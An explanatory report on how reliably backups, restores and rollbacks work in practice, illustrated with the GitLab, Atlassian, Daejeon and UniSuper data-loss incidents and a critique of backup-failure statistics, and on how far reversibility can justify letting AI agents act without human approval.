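# How reliable rollback and restore are in practice, and how far they can justify autonomy for AI agents

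## What does it mean to undo an action, and why does it matter for AI agents?

Undoing an action on a computer system means bringing the system to the state it would be in if nobody had taken the action. Operators can attempt this by rebuilding lost data from a stored copy (a restore), returning software, settings or data to an earlier version kept for that purpose (a rollback), or taking a new action that offsets the old one, such as issuing a refund. The ability to undo actions matters more now that companies let AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by itself, change files and databases without asking a person first. Part of the case for allowing this is that somebody can reverse the agents' mistakes.

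Suppose an online shop keeps its orders in a database table, with one row per order. At 14:00 somebody deletes the table by mistake. The last backup was made at 02:00, and the shop takes 100 orders an hour on average. Its other tables, for customers and payments, are intact and still gaining rows.

### The means of recovery

A backup is a copy of data, stored apart from the live system, that operators can load back into it. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, calls a copy that can't be loaded back an archive, which suits auditors who can wait a week for old records. If the shop's 02:00 copy is a backup, operators can restore the table as it stood at 02:00, but it will lack the 1,200 orders placed since.

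A snapshot records the state of a disk or database at one moment. Operators can usually restore one quickly. Google describes keeping a few days' worth, taken several hours apart. A snapshot from noon would cut the shop's loss from twelve hours to two hours.

Many shops also run a replica, a second live copy of the database that takes over if the first machine breaks. It has to copy every change within seconds, including deletions, so by 14:01 the replica has no orders table either. A replica therefore protects against the loss of a machine, but not against a mistaken command that the database carried out correctly.

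Restoring a database to a moment between backups requires the transaction log, a running record of every change. *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)*, part of the manual for the widely used open-source database PostgreSQL, explains the method. Operators load a full copy, replay the log from there, and stop at whatever moment they choose. In the manual's example, which is close to the shop's case, someone drops a table at 5:15 on a Tuesday afternoon, notices the mistake at noon on Wednesday, and restores the database to its state at 5:14 on Tuesday. The shop would load its 02:00 copy, replay almost twelve hours of changes, and stop at 13:59.

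This works only if the log survives in an unbroken sequence from the backup onward. If the server's disk is also lost, only the part of the log already copied elsewhere can be used, and PostgreSQL's documentation suggests forcing such a copy about once a minute. The operators also need to know when to stop replaying the log. As Hagander points out in *Locating the recovery point just before a dropped table*, they may not know exactly when the table vanished, and stepping through the log one transaction at a time until the table disappears is very slow.

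The method also restores all the databases on the server together, even if only one table was lost. Suppose the operators notice the loss at 14:30 and rewind everything to 13:59. They recover the orders but lose 31 minutes of new customers and payments. They can avoid this by restoring onto a spare machine and copying only the orders table across. But they then have to reconcile old data with new (a payment from 14:10 may have no matching order), and Google warns that such merging makes a restore much more complicated.

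Version rollback deals with a different kind of damage. If the deletion came from a faulty clean-up job in a new release of the shop's software, going back to the previous release stops the job but does not restore the deleted rows. Conversely, PostgreSQL's log recovery restores data but not configuration files, because administrators edit those by hand.

Going back one version can also remove the wrong change. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this with Git, a program that keeps successive versions of files. They had an agent save a version and a colleague save another on top, then ran the usual command for undoing the latest one. The command removed the colleague's version from the history and left the agent's in place.

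Restoring a stored copy does not repair all damage. Suppose that at 14:05 an automatic job at the shop found 40 payments without orders, refunded them and emailed the customers that their orders were cancelled. The shop now needs compensating actions, which are new actions that offset earlier ones without erasing them. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives the examples of sending a correction after a wrong email and cancelling a ticket for a fee.

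### Recovery point and recovery time

Two figures describe how good a recovery is. The recovery point is the moment to which operators can restore the data, and anything the shop wrote after it is lost. The recovery time is how long the service or data is unavailable until recovery is complete.

Both terms come from contingency planning, where they usually refer to targets. The *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines a recovery point objective and a recovery time objective. It adds that the time objective must normally be shorter than the longest outage the organisation can tolerate, because staff still need time to reprocess data afterwards. The shop can set these objectives in advance, but it learns its actual figures only by recovering something.

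Suppose the operators take half an hour to notice the loss, two hours to load the backup and half an hour to check the result. If they have only the backup, the orders table is back at 17:00, with a recovery time of three hours and a recovery point of 02:00, and 1,200 orders are gone. If the log also survives and takes another hour to replay, the table is back at 18:00, with a recovery time of four hours and a recovery point of 13:59, and the shop loses one or two orders. Replaying the log takes longer the older the last full copy is.

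These durations are invented, but the pattern is common. In Google's illustration, a transaction reaches a replica in seconds, exporting the database takes 40 minutes, and fully backing up the underlying file system takes hours. Loading a copy back probably takes as long as making it. Spending more can improve both figures. NIST describes a balance between the cost of downtime, which rises with every hour, and the cost of the equipment needed to shorten it.

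### Agents, tool calls, permissions and approvals

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A tool call is a single use of a tool with particular inputs. If an agent had deleted the shop's orders, it would have done so in one tool call containing a one-line database command.

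A permission is a standing rule about which tool calls an agent may make. For example, an agent may be allowed to read every table, write to three of them and delete none. An approval request pauses the agent before a particular call so that a person can review the call and accept or refuse it. Autonomy is, loosely, how far the agent works without such direction. Developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that they can set it deliberately for a given set of capabilities instead of letting it rise as models improve.

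Whether a person must approve an action is separate from whether anyone can undo it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) says that approval depends on the design of the oversight, while reversibility depends on the action itself, including how the tool works and how difficult or expensive it is to roll back in practice. A manager's approval would not have made the 14:00 deletion any easier to reverse. The setting does matter, because the same command that ruins the shop's afternoon is harmless on a test copy of the database.

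People stop approving each action as they get used to an agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks before each action by default. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening. Because people intervene after the agent has begun to act, intervention helps most where they can still put right what it has done.

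### Reversibility as a ceiling on autonomy

The argument that connects undo with autonomy has three steps:

1. Agents will make mistakes, and checks beforehand will not catch all of them.
2. A mistake that somebody can undo costs little.
3. So an agent may act alone as far as undo reaches, and beyond that point it should ask.

Ghanem's framework for AI in software security, presented in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), uses five criteria to set the maximum level of autonomy for each kind of action. He ranks reversibility first because it "converts an error into a cost". The relevant distinction is between approved autonomy, in which a person accepts each action, and bounded autonomy, in which the agent works alone within limits that people set in advance, while a supervisor can halt it and later audits a sample of its work. Even when an action is reversible, severe consequences or exposure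 to attackers can still restrict an agent to a lower level.

*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026), a planning theory paper, proposes much the same rule. It calls an action reversible within a budget *k* if an agent can undo its outcomes at a cost of at most *k*, and suggests handing the decision to a person where no acceptable budget exists. A shopping agent could then fill a cart on its own but would ask before placing an order that is expensive to return. Guidance from IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, also lists irreversible actions among the checkpoints that call for human approval.

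A person who has to approve hundreds of harmless actions stops reading them. Ghanem argues that approving every action at high volume catches fewer errors than auditing a sample of well-bounded ones, but he offers this as a hypothesis and ran no experiment. If reversible actions need no approval, reviewers can save their attention for the few actions that do need it.

Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls and found that only 0.8%, about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Under the ceiling argument, an agent could make almost all the others without asking, at least as far as reversibility is concerned. However, the figure comes from Claude's reading of each call in context, not from attempts to undo anything. It measures assumed recoverability, which is what people can undo according to a policy, a label or a model. True recoverability is what a particular actor can in fact undo in a particular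 system at a particular time. The shop's policy may well list table deletion as reversible because there is a nightly backup, but staff can undo the deletion only if the 02:00 file loads, the log is unbroken and someone on duty has the password.

Few people dispute that agents make mistakes, but the assumption that undoable mistakes do little harm needs testing, because in practice people tend to treat an action as undoable if it is labelled that way. Outage reports, studies of failed upgrades and restores, and cases in which agents destroyed data can all help test it. Waghmare and Sufi conclude from their own trials that having an undo command is not enough to justify autonomy. Similarly, Ghanem's framework lets an agent disconnect a live server from the network on its own only if automatic restoration exists and somebody has tested it.

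### When an undo has succeeded

A restore command can finish without an error and still leave the shop in trouble. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo by its consequences rather than by the command, because reverting a local file does not retract a release that has already gone out. By that standard, an undo succeeds if it is complete, happens in time, preserves later work and leaves no effects outside the system. Each of these is a matter of degree, so the shop can decide beforehand that losing two orders is tolerable but losing 1,200 is not.

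An undo is complete when it restores everything the action changed. Waghmare and Sufi say this requires a full record of the earlier state and an actor who can already write it back without anyone else's help. Omissions can be small and easy to miss. When Waghmare and Sufi undid a saved version during an unfinished merge in Git, the undo restored the files and the history but not the markers recording that a merge was under way.

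An undo can be complete and still come too late. Google recounts the case of an email provider whose users lost access to their mail for over a week and then heard that it was gone for good. Several days later, the provider found that it could recover everything, but by then users had set up other accounts, and some never came back. The shop might need its table back by 16:00, when the warehouse prints its packing lists, so restoring it at 17:00 or 18:00 would be too late.

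Later work is whatever people legitimately did after the mistake. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited it too, and the experimenters restored the copy saved before the agent began. The restore erased the colleague's edit in all eight trials. A merge that compared the saved, agent-edited and current versions removed only the agent's change when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file alone for a person to sort out when they touched the same line. The files were small and artificial, so the trials don't measure how often such losses happen, but they show why the state a system was in before a mistake can differ from the state it would be in if the mistake had never happened.

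Released effects are consequences that have left the system, like the shop's 40 refunds and cancellation emails. Under Waghmare and Sufi's definition, exact restoration requires that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Even if the operators had restored every order by 14:06, the emails would have been sent a minute earlier. The shop can apologise and ask for payment again, but a customer who has already bought the same thing elsewhere may no longer want the order.

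## Why do backups fail when they are needed?

The imaginary shop could recover its orders only if the 02:00 copy existed, loaded, and contained the data everyone assumed it did. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects online, had to find out whether its own backups met those conditions on the night of 31 January 2017, after an engineer deleted most of its main database. It nominally had four recovery mechanisms, but the one it recovered with existed mainly for a different purpose.

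### GitLab, January 2017

GitLab.com ran on one primary PostgreSQL server with one replica. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that the load on the database began to climb at about 19:00 UTC. Engineers suspected spammers, and later found that part of the load came from a background job that was deleting a GitLab employee's account. A troll had reported the account for abuse, and staff had then scheduled it for removal by accident.

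By about 23:00 the replica could no longer catch up, because the primary had discarded transaction logs that the replica still needed. GitLab did not archive those logs, so the engineers had to empty the replica's data directory and copy the whole database again. One of them emptied it and started the copying program, which normally waits silently until the primary begins to send data. Neither GitLab's operating instructions nor the program's documentation made this clear, and the program appeared to have hung. The engineers changed two settings and restarted the primary, but the program still appeared to hang.

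At about 23:30 an engineer guessed that leftover files from the earlier attempts were getting in the way and decided to clear the replica's directory again. The engineer ran the command on the primary instead, noticed after a second or two, and stopped it. In its first report the next day, GitLab (2017) wrote that only about 4.5 GB of around 300 GB remained. According to the same report, the engineer had planned to sign off for the night, but then the replication trouble began.

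The accident happened during a repair that had already removed one of the protections. Unlike the shop's lost table, GitLab's data was deleted at the file level, beneath the database, so the deletion would not have spread to the replica. A few hours earlier, GitLab could have switched to the replica and lost very little, but by 23:30 the replica was empty because the engineers were rebuilding it. Operators tend to do their riskiest work when something is already broken, so fewer safeguards will be in place then than on an ordinary day.

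The engineers next looked for the daily backup, a full export of the database that a program called pg_dump was supposed to upload to Amazon's storage service. The storage folder was empty. GitLab's database ran PostgreSQL 9.6, and pg_dump stops with an error if its major version doesn't match the database's. GitLab's installation package included both 9.2 and 9.6, and chose between them by looking for a version file in the database's data directory. But the daily job ran on an application server, which had no such directory, so the package defaulted to 9.2 and the export failed.

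Each failure triggered an email warning. The receiving mail server rejected these emails because GitLab had not set up sender authentication for automatic jobs, so nobody saw them. GitLab also deleted old backups automatically, and its engineers suspected that this had removed the earlier ones.

This is a silent failure, in which a backup or rollback mechanism stops working without anyone noticing. GitLab relied on receiving a message when a backup failed, so if the message didn't arrive, the backup appeared to have succeeded. Checking for the backup itself would have been safer. One engineer noticed that night that the job seemed to be producing files of only a few bytes, which a daily check of file sizes would have caught long before. GitLab has since added the state of its backups to a monitoring dashboard.

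GitLab could also have used disk snapshots from Microsoft's Azure cloud, where it rented its servers. It had enabled them for its file servers but not its database servers, because staff assumed that the other backups were enough. Snapshots might not have helped much anyway, because restoring one to a machine under a different storage account could take days, and in one earlier case took over a week.

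That left the snapshots that GitLab made on the database server with a standard Linux disk tool. A job took one every 24 hours and loaded it into the staging environment, a private copy of the site for testing changes. The latest automatic snapshot was almost a day old, but GitLab restored from one that an engineer had taken by hand at 17:20 that afternoon to get fresh data for testing a way to spread the database load.

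GitLab's standard backup, its replica and its cloud snapshots all turned out to be useless that night, but it recovered using a six-hour-old snapshot that the engineer had taken by hand for a load test. People often retell the story as one in which all the backups failed, because GitLab's first report said that of five backup and replication techniques "none are working reliably or set up in the first place". The next sentence of that report says that GitLab restored a six-hour-old backup. The daily snapshots were also working as intended, so without the one taken by hand GitLab would still have recovered everything up to the early hours of 31 January, losing almost 24 hours of data instead of about six.

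Restoring from a test copy slowed GitLab's recovery and left some data missing. To save money, GitLab kept the staging environment, where the copy was stored, on slow disks in another region, and copying the data back took around 18 hours. The copy also lacked all webhooks, the settings that make GitLab notify a customer's other systems when something happens. GitLab removes them from staging so that tests can't trigger real events. Engineers had to load the original snapshot into a separate database, export the webhooks, and import them into the restored site. They also increased all the database's ID counters by 100,000 so that new records would not reuse numbers assigned during the lost hours.

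The site was fully back at around 18:00 UTC on 1 February. The recovery took about 18 and a half hours and restored the database to its state at 17:20 the previous day. GitLab estimates that it lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The deletion did not affect program code and wikis, which were stored on other servers. GitLab later used the code to rebuild the lost projects in a basic form, without their issues or merge requests (the discussions and proposed changes attached to a project).

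GitLab traced the failure through a series of "why" questions and found that nobody had regularly tested the backup procedure because nobody was responsible for doing so. The company then began taking hourly snapshots, and set out to automate restore tests and appoint an owner for the durability of its data. It chose not to focus on blocking dangerous commands, since a guard on the delete command prevents only one of many ways to lose data. Its stated ideal is an environment where people can make mistakes and recover quickly. This is close to the argument for letting agents act alone when their actions can be undone, but GitLab adds the condition that staff must regularly carry out the recovery procedures.

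### Atlassian, April 2022

Atlassian, which sells the task tracker Jira and the document-sharing system Confluence, needed two weeks to restore service to some of its customers even though, unlike GitLab, it had usable backups of nearly everything.

Atlassian (2022) explains in its review of the incident that it wanted to remove an obsolete app from customers' sites, each of which holds all the products a customer uses. The team requesting the deletion provided the IDs of whole sites instead of the app's IDs. The deletion interface accepted both kinds and deleted whatever the ID pointed to, without a warning.

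Several checks missed the mistake. Reviewers looked at how the script called the interface but not at the list of identifiers. Engineers tried the script in a test environment, but the identifiers didn't exist there, so the test could not expose the problem. They then ran it in production on a batch of 30 sites, which worked because somebody had compiled that list before the mix-up. The next run began at 07:38 UTC on 5 April and deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the script used a standard deletion process. The first sign of trouble was a customer's support ticket at 07:46.

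Atlassian had sound backups but no tool for restoring several hundred customers into a system that its other customers were still using. It could return any of its databases to a chosen moment in the past 30 days, nobody could alter the stored copies, and staff regularly tested restoring them. Staff had also restored single sites before, and they could rebuild all customers together in a new environment.

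Restoring the data was difficult because each Atlassian database held records from many customers. Rewinding a database would have erased everything that the unaffected customers had written since the deletion, and over 99.6% of Atlassian's customers and users had lost nothing and were still working. Staff therefore had to extract each deleted customer's records from the backups and merge them into the running databases. The shop had faced the same problem, but Atlassian faced it across hundreds of sites and many connected services.

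Atlassian first tried to create a new site for each deleted one and load the old data into it. The new sites had new identifiers, but records throughout Atlassian's systems and in other companies' apps still contained the old ones, so staff had to find and replace them. The process took around 70 steps and about 48 hours for each batch of sites. At that speed, the last customers would have waited three weeks.

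On 9 April engineers proposed restoring the deleted records under their original identifiers. This removed more than half of the earlier steps and allowed many of the rest to run in parallel, so restoring a site took about 12 hours. But the engineers had to rewrite much of the automation they had just built and test everything again, while other teams continued with the old method. The old method restored 112 sites, which had 53% of the affected users, and the new one restored the other 771.

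Atlassian restored service to the first customers on 8 April and to the last on 18 April. It missed its recovery time objective but met its recovery point objective of one hour, since the restored data stopped only five minutes before the deletion. But in early restores for 57 customers, staff retrieving snapshots by hand picked ones that were too old for some databases. They discovered this in a later audit and recovered the rest of the data from the backups.

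The script had also deleted the sites' web addresses and their administrators' contact details. Atlassian's support form required a valid site address, so most of the affected customers could not report that their site was gone. Atlassian spent days rebuilding its contact list from billing records and old support tickets, and it now plans to keep copies of these details outside the product. A recovery plan can easily depend on something the accident has destroyed, such as a telephone list, a password store or the recovery instructions.

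Atlassian also committed to using "soft deletes" everywhere, which hide data and erase it only after a waiting period. Until then, a deletion can be undone by unhiding the data instead of rebuilding it. By November 2022, Atlassian had reduced the number of services that could carry out deletions and was preparing to add a delay before deleting any site.

### South Korea, September 2025

South Korea's government lost data that it had never copied when a state data centre in Daejeon caught fire on 26 September 2025. The fire began while workers were moving lithium batteries from a server room to the basement to make the building safer. *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026), a reform plan by the country's National AI Strategy Committee, reports that one battery sparked, the fire gutted a server room on the fifth floor, and operators shut down all 709 government systems in the building.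 Lee (2025), in *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup*, reported that the postal service and the emergency call line were among the services that stopped.

The burnt room contained G-Drive, an online file store with 858 terabytes of government officials' work data. Within a week, the government judged the data difficult to recover because nobody had backed it up, according to Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*.

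The Korean journalist 김 (2026) reports in *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공* that state auditors later found the data centre had left G-Drive out of its backups because the files were large and unstructured (ordinary documents rather than database records). It had excluded a large data set belonging to the national fire agency for the same reason, although the size of data, which makes it expensive to copy, has no bearing on how much people will miss it. Both are permanently lost.

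The auditors also found that 237 of the 709 systems kept their original data and their backup in the same server room. The fire probably destroyed both copies for only some of these systems, although 김 writes that it destroyed both together. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) counted just 96 destroyed systems in the burnt room. The others were at risk of losing both copies but did not lose them this time.

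TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reported that 95 of the 96 destroyed systems had backups, G-Drive being the exception. That early count may offer false reassurance if it includes backups kept a few metres from the originals, since a backup's survival depends on where it is stored.

Many systems outside the burnt room took weeks to restore, even though their data had survived. Technicians had to repair the air conditioning, clean dust out of storage machines and reconnect the power. A data centre official told the committee's task force that many systems had no standby site and too little live copying, so staff restored backups by hand and waited for new equipment. The cabinet did not approve the 130 billion won (about $90 million) for replacement machines until 21 October, almost four weeks after the fire. By 14 November, 693 systems were running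 again in Daejeon. The government moved the other 16 to a centre in Daegu, and the last of them came back on 30 December, 95 days after the fire.

A standby site is a second installation, some distance away, that can take over when the main one is lost. The auditors found that 54 of the 709 systems had some kind of standby arrangement, and only seven of those used it in the recovery. An official at one agency told the task force that the agency had asked for standby systems for its most important services in March 2024, before the failure. The official said the data centre refused in April because it had not yet settled its policy on them.

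The auditors put the total damage at 351 billion won. About 71% of this was indirect, from lost work files, officials' wasted time and inconvenience to citizens. In October 2026 the government announced that its most important systems would recover from a disaster within one hour (최, 2026, *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄*). It has not yet shown that it can meet this target.

### UniSuper, May 2024

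Distance does not always protect a backup, although the Korean case might suggest it does. UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, kept duplicates of its systems in separate locations and lost them all at once.

UniSuper ran its systems in a private cloud, a set of virtual machines that Google operated for it. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the loss to early 2023, when Google's staff set up this environment with an internal tool and left one field blank. The tool filled in a default that nobody knew about, a one-year term, and the system automatically deleted the environment when the term ended. Google warns customers before deletions they have requested, but UniSuper had not requested this one, so it got no warning.

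In a joint statement with Google Cloud during the outage, UniSuper (2024) said it had kept duplicates in two geographies to protect against loss, and that the deletion had removed both. Google's later account describes a single environment spread over two zones, which are separate groups of data centres within one region. Either way, the duplicates all belonged to the same subscription, so ending it deleted every copy, although they would have protected UniSuper against a fire like the one in Daejeon.

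In such a case, whatever causes the damage also makes the backup unusable. The usual reasoning about spare copies assumes that they fail independently. If each of two copies has a 1% chance of being unusable, both will then be unusable only once in 10,000 times. But the second copy gives no protection against a command that can delete both. GitLab's replica and primary were separate machines, yet the same engineers, with the same access, emptied both within a few hours.

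UniSuper recovered because the deletion did not reach all of its backups. According to the joint statement, backups held with another provider reduced the data loss and helped the restoration. Google adds that backups in its own storage service, in the same region as the deleted environment, were also unharmed, and that these and third-party backup software were instrumental in the recovery. TechSpot reported that UniSuper had lost its backups on Google Cloud as well, which Google's account contradicts. Google has an interest in how people see the incident, but a note UniSuper added to its own statement refers readers to Google's account as a clarification.

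The backups in Google's storage service were physically close to the data they protected, but they survived because they belonged to a different service that the expiry did not affect. UniSuper's duplicates were further apart and were lost. The distance between two copies affects whether a fire or flood could destroy both, but whether a mistake could do so depends on accounts, permissions and automatic rules.

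Recovery was slow even with the data available. Teams from both companies worked around the clock for several days to rebuild the environment, its network and security settings, and the applications on hundreds of virtual machines. Members could not use the fund's online services for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*.

### Which failures would a restore drill reveal?

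Backups failed in six ways across the four incidents. In a restore drill, staff restore a backup and check the result. The table shows what a drill would have to include to expose each failure in advance.

| Failure mode | Case | Would a drill reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never taken | The Daejeon data centre left G-Drive out of its backups | Only if staff start from a list of the data they need, not a list of the backups they have |
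| Silent failure | GitLab's daily export failed and its mail server rejected the warnings | Yes, at the first attempt |
| Incomplete | GitLab's staging copy had no webhooks | Yes, if staff compare the restored system with the live one |
| Stored with what it protects | 237 Korean systems had original and backup in one room; UniSuper's duplicates shared a subscription | Only if staff treat the original's building, accounts and passwords as lost |
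| Too slow | GitLab needed around 18 hours to copy its data back | Yes, if staff restore the full amount of data and time it |
| No rehearsed procedure | Atlassian could restore one site but not hundreds | Only if the drill resembles the real loss in size and kind |

Even a crude restore drill would have exposed the problem at GitLab, because anyone who tried to restore the daily export would have found an empty folder within minutes. Such a drill would also expose most other silent failures, since it requires the backup file itself rather than a message about it.

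Atlassian tested its backups regularly, practised for the loss of a data centre, and had restored individual sites for customers who deleted their own data by accident. All of that worked, but it didn't prepare Atlassian for a loss that was bigger than one site and smaller than the whole system. A successful drill is evidence only that staff can recover from the kind of loss they rehearsed. If an AI agent has permission to delete records, the relevant drill is therefore to restore the records it could delete into a system that other people are still using.

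Backups stored in the same building as the original data can pass every ordinary drill, because the building is intact when staff load them. To expose this weakness, a drill has to remove something that the restore might depend on. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state-owned electricity company, has a standby site with a recovery time objective of four hours, and tests it by cutting the power to its own headquarters without notice. The company told the Korean task force that realistic drills interrupt services, so they depend on the determination of whoever is in charge. An organisation worried about mistaken deletions could similarly have staff restore the data without using any account that was able to delete it.

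A missing backup is the hardest of these problems to find with a drill, because there is nothing to restore. The Korean reform plan requires realistic drills at least once a year, but only for institutions that have set up disaster recovery. This rule would not have exposed the missing backup of G-Drive. To find it, someone would have had to go through the systems one at a time and ask what would happen if each disappeared.

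Drills can also cause the damage they are meant to prevent. In March 2019 an engineer at the University of Cambridge was testing an automated restore procedure for the university's GitLab installation. The university's *GitLab Data Loss Incident Report* (2019) explains that a programming error had changed the procedure's default target from the test system to the live one. The test overwrote the live system with an older backup and erased about 22 hours of users' work. The system slowed down during the test, but staff attributed this to an unrelated surge in load.

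The team had a newer backup, made about ten minutes before the accident, but for roughly an hour they could not tell whether it was from before or after the overwrite. By then, they assumed that users had begun to rebuild their projects, and another restore would have erased that work. They loaded the newer backup into a separate copy of the site and let users move their missing work across by hand. The procedure no longer has a default target, and whoever runs it must now type the name of the system to overwrite.

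## How often do restores and rollbacks fail?

The outages at GitLab, Atlassian, UniSuper and the Daejeon data centre are well known because recovery was difficult, so they can't show how often recovery fails. An organisation deciding whether to let an agent delete records would want to know the undo failure rate, the probability that an undo fails to restore what it should when somebody needs it. Calculating it requires knowing how many times people needed an undo and how many of those times it failed. Most published figures lack one of these numbers or count something else, such as nightly backup jobs or serious outages.

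### The claim that 58% of backups fail

The most widely quoted figure comes from Veeam, a company that sells backup software. Its press release *CXO Research* (2021) reports that 58% of backups fail, but further down it gives 58% as the share of recoveries that fail. A backup fails when the job doesn't produce a usable copy, while a recovery fails when staff can't load a copy back, and the 58% figure measures neither of these.

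The underlying survey appears in Veeam's *2021 Data Protection Report* (2021). In December 2020 the market research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,000 IT decision-makers in 28 countries, all at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. According to their answers, 37% of backups ended with errors or overran the time set aside for them, and 34% of restores missed the expected service level, which for a restore is mainly a time limit. A footnote then multiplies the two success rates:

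0.63 × 0.66 ≈ 0.42

Veeam treats the 42% as the chance of getting a server back, and the remaining 58% as failure.

Both percentages count lateness as failure. A backup due by 05:00 that finishes at 05:20 counts toward the 37%, even though operators can still load it. Atlassian's restores in 2022 would count toward the 34% because they missed the company's time objective, although they eventually brought back almost everything. Delays still matter, for example to a warehouse waiting for its packing lists, but a reader who sees "58% of recoveries fail" will assume that the data was lost.

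The multiplication also wrongly assumes that each restore depends on a single backup job. If one night's backup failed, the imaginary shop would load the previous night's copy and lose an extra day of orders. If each nightly job failed 37% of the time, independently of the others, three in a row would fail only about 5% of the time. But backup failures are often not independent. GitLab's nightly export, for example, would have kept failing until somebody fixed it. The chance of having no recent copy therefore depends mostly on how long a fault goes unnoticed, which the percentage of failed jobs doesn't measure.

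The footnote may also count some failures twice. A restore that misses its target because the backup was bad is already included in the 34%, and multiplying by the backup success rate counts it again.

The 34% is therefore the survey's closest figure to a failure rate for restores, but it combines late restores with restores that never worked. Computer Weekly's *Survey* reported it as "34% of restores failing", without the time limit. The figure is also an average of managers' estimates, and Veeam had a commercial reason to prefer a high number, since its report recommends replacing older backup systems. Veeam did publish the calculation behind the 58% in a footnote.

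### Recovery from ransomware and from ordinary mistakes

Veeam's more recent figures, on ransomware, come from a survey of more than 900 senior IT, security and risk leaders for its 2026 report. According to Channel Post MEA's *Veeam Reveals a Growing Gap Between Cyber Resilience Confidence and Actual Recovery*, 90% were confident that they could recover from a cyber incident within their target times. Organisations where ransomware had affected operations or data recovered an average of 72% of the affected data. Only 28% of them recovered all of it, and 44% recovered less than three quarters.

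The two numbers measure different things, although Veeam presents the difference between them as a gap between confidence and reality. Of everyone surveyed, 90% were confident they could recover quickly enough. Of the victims that suffered damage, 28% fully recovered their data. An organisation that was running again within its target time with 98% of its data would have been right to feel confident, but it would not be among the 28%. The second figure is also calculated without the organisations that stopped an attack before it did any harm.

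Still, the losses amounted to more than a few missing files. Victims recovered 72% of their data on average. Of these victims, 28% recovered everything, and another 28% recovered between three quarters and all of their data. If the average covers the same victims as the other two figures, the remaining 44% must have recovered between 36% and 52% of their data on average.

These figures probably overstate how often people fail to recover from an ordinary mistake. Ransomware attackers commonly look for the backups and destroy them first, because a victim who can restore has less reason to pay. They also tend to damage many systems at once, and staff have to restore them all at the same time. Staff must also check that a backup doesn't contain the attackers' software, which can force them to use an older one. When somebody deletes the wrong table by mistake, the backups are usually intact, the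 neighbouring systems still work, and someone may notice the loss within an hour.

Ransomware is an extreme example of a shared cause, where the event that does the damage also disables some of the ways to undo it. This happened by accident at UniSuper. The ransomware figures are therefore a poor guide to mistaken deletions that leave the backups alone, but a more reasonable guide to mistakes made with an account that can also delete the backups.

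Surveys that aren't limited to ransomware give less alarming results, though they are hard to interpret. In Veeam's *The State of Data Backup*, a late-2024 survey of 115 American IT workers, 54% recovered lost data within a day and about 36% needed one to three days. The survey also found that 30% had lost data permanently. If this means that 30% of respondents had at least one permanent loss, the failure rate per restore depends on how many restores each of them had attempted. It would be 30% with one restore each, about 7% with five, and about 3.5% with ten.

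A survey by OpenText (2025), which also sells backup software, found a similar gap. Of its respondents, 97% were confident in their protection, but 51% had lost data in a cyberattack and 45% had experienced accidental deletion. That suggests ordinary mistakes are nearly as common as attacks, but it doesn't show how many of the deletions people reversed.

Machine logs don't depend on what managers remember or choose to report. *Getting Back Up* (Amvrosiadis and Bhadkamkar, 2016) analysed three years of records from more than 20,000 installations of backup software, covering 775 million jobs. Misconfiguration caused most of the errors, as it did at GitLab. Error rates stayed stable over time and across software versions. Although Bhadkamkar worked for Veritas, a backup vendor, these logs are much firmer evidence than a survey. However, job error logs would not reveal an incomplete copy like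 the one GitLab restored.

Government auditors, who have no backup software to sell, found that a third of the Daejeon systems kept the original and its backup in the same room. This measures how many systems were badly prepared, not how many restores failed.

### How often rollback ends an incident

Figures for rollback come mainly from companies' records of their own incidents (outages or periods of poor service). The best-known figures come from *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022), by Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, which examines serious incidents at Microsoft Teams. Satarin's 2023 slides summarising the paper list how engineers ended 152 of them. Rollback was the most common remedy, at 22.4% (34 incidents), just ahead of changes to infrastructure at 21.1%. It was significantly quicker than repairing code or settings by hand. Rollback ended 47% of the incidents caused by a faulty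 setting, but that is only nine out of 19.

Rollback ended a smaller share of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, such as the one through which customers use OpenAI's models. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that rollback ended 15.2% of serious incidents. Engineers returned to an earlier version of the software in 8.9% of incidents and reversed a change of settings in 6.3%. The paper omits the raw counts because of company policy, so outsiders can't tell how many rollbacks these percentages represent.

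Infrastructure problems such as worn-out graphics processors caused 27.2% of the AI incidents, and customers' misuse of the service caused another 14.1%. Returning to an older version rarely helps with either, so it would be wrong to conclude that rollback works worse for AI services than for Teams. Engineers traced the remaining 58.7% to code, settings or operating errors. If all the rollbacks took place among those incidents, rollback ended about 26% of them.

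*Anatomy of a Fix* (Georgiev, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, shows even more clearly how much the denominator matters. Georgiev had a language model sort 1,268 public incident reports by remedy, and it assigned 59 to rollback. That is 4.7% of all the reports, but 20% of the 299 that describe how the company fixed the problem. The model also missed one of the three rollbacks in a sample that Georgiev had labelled by hand, so the true number may be higher.

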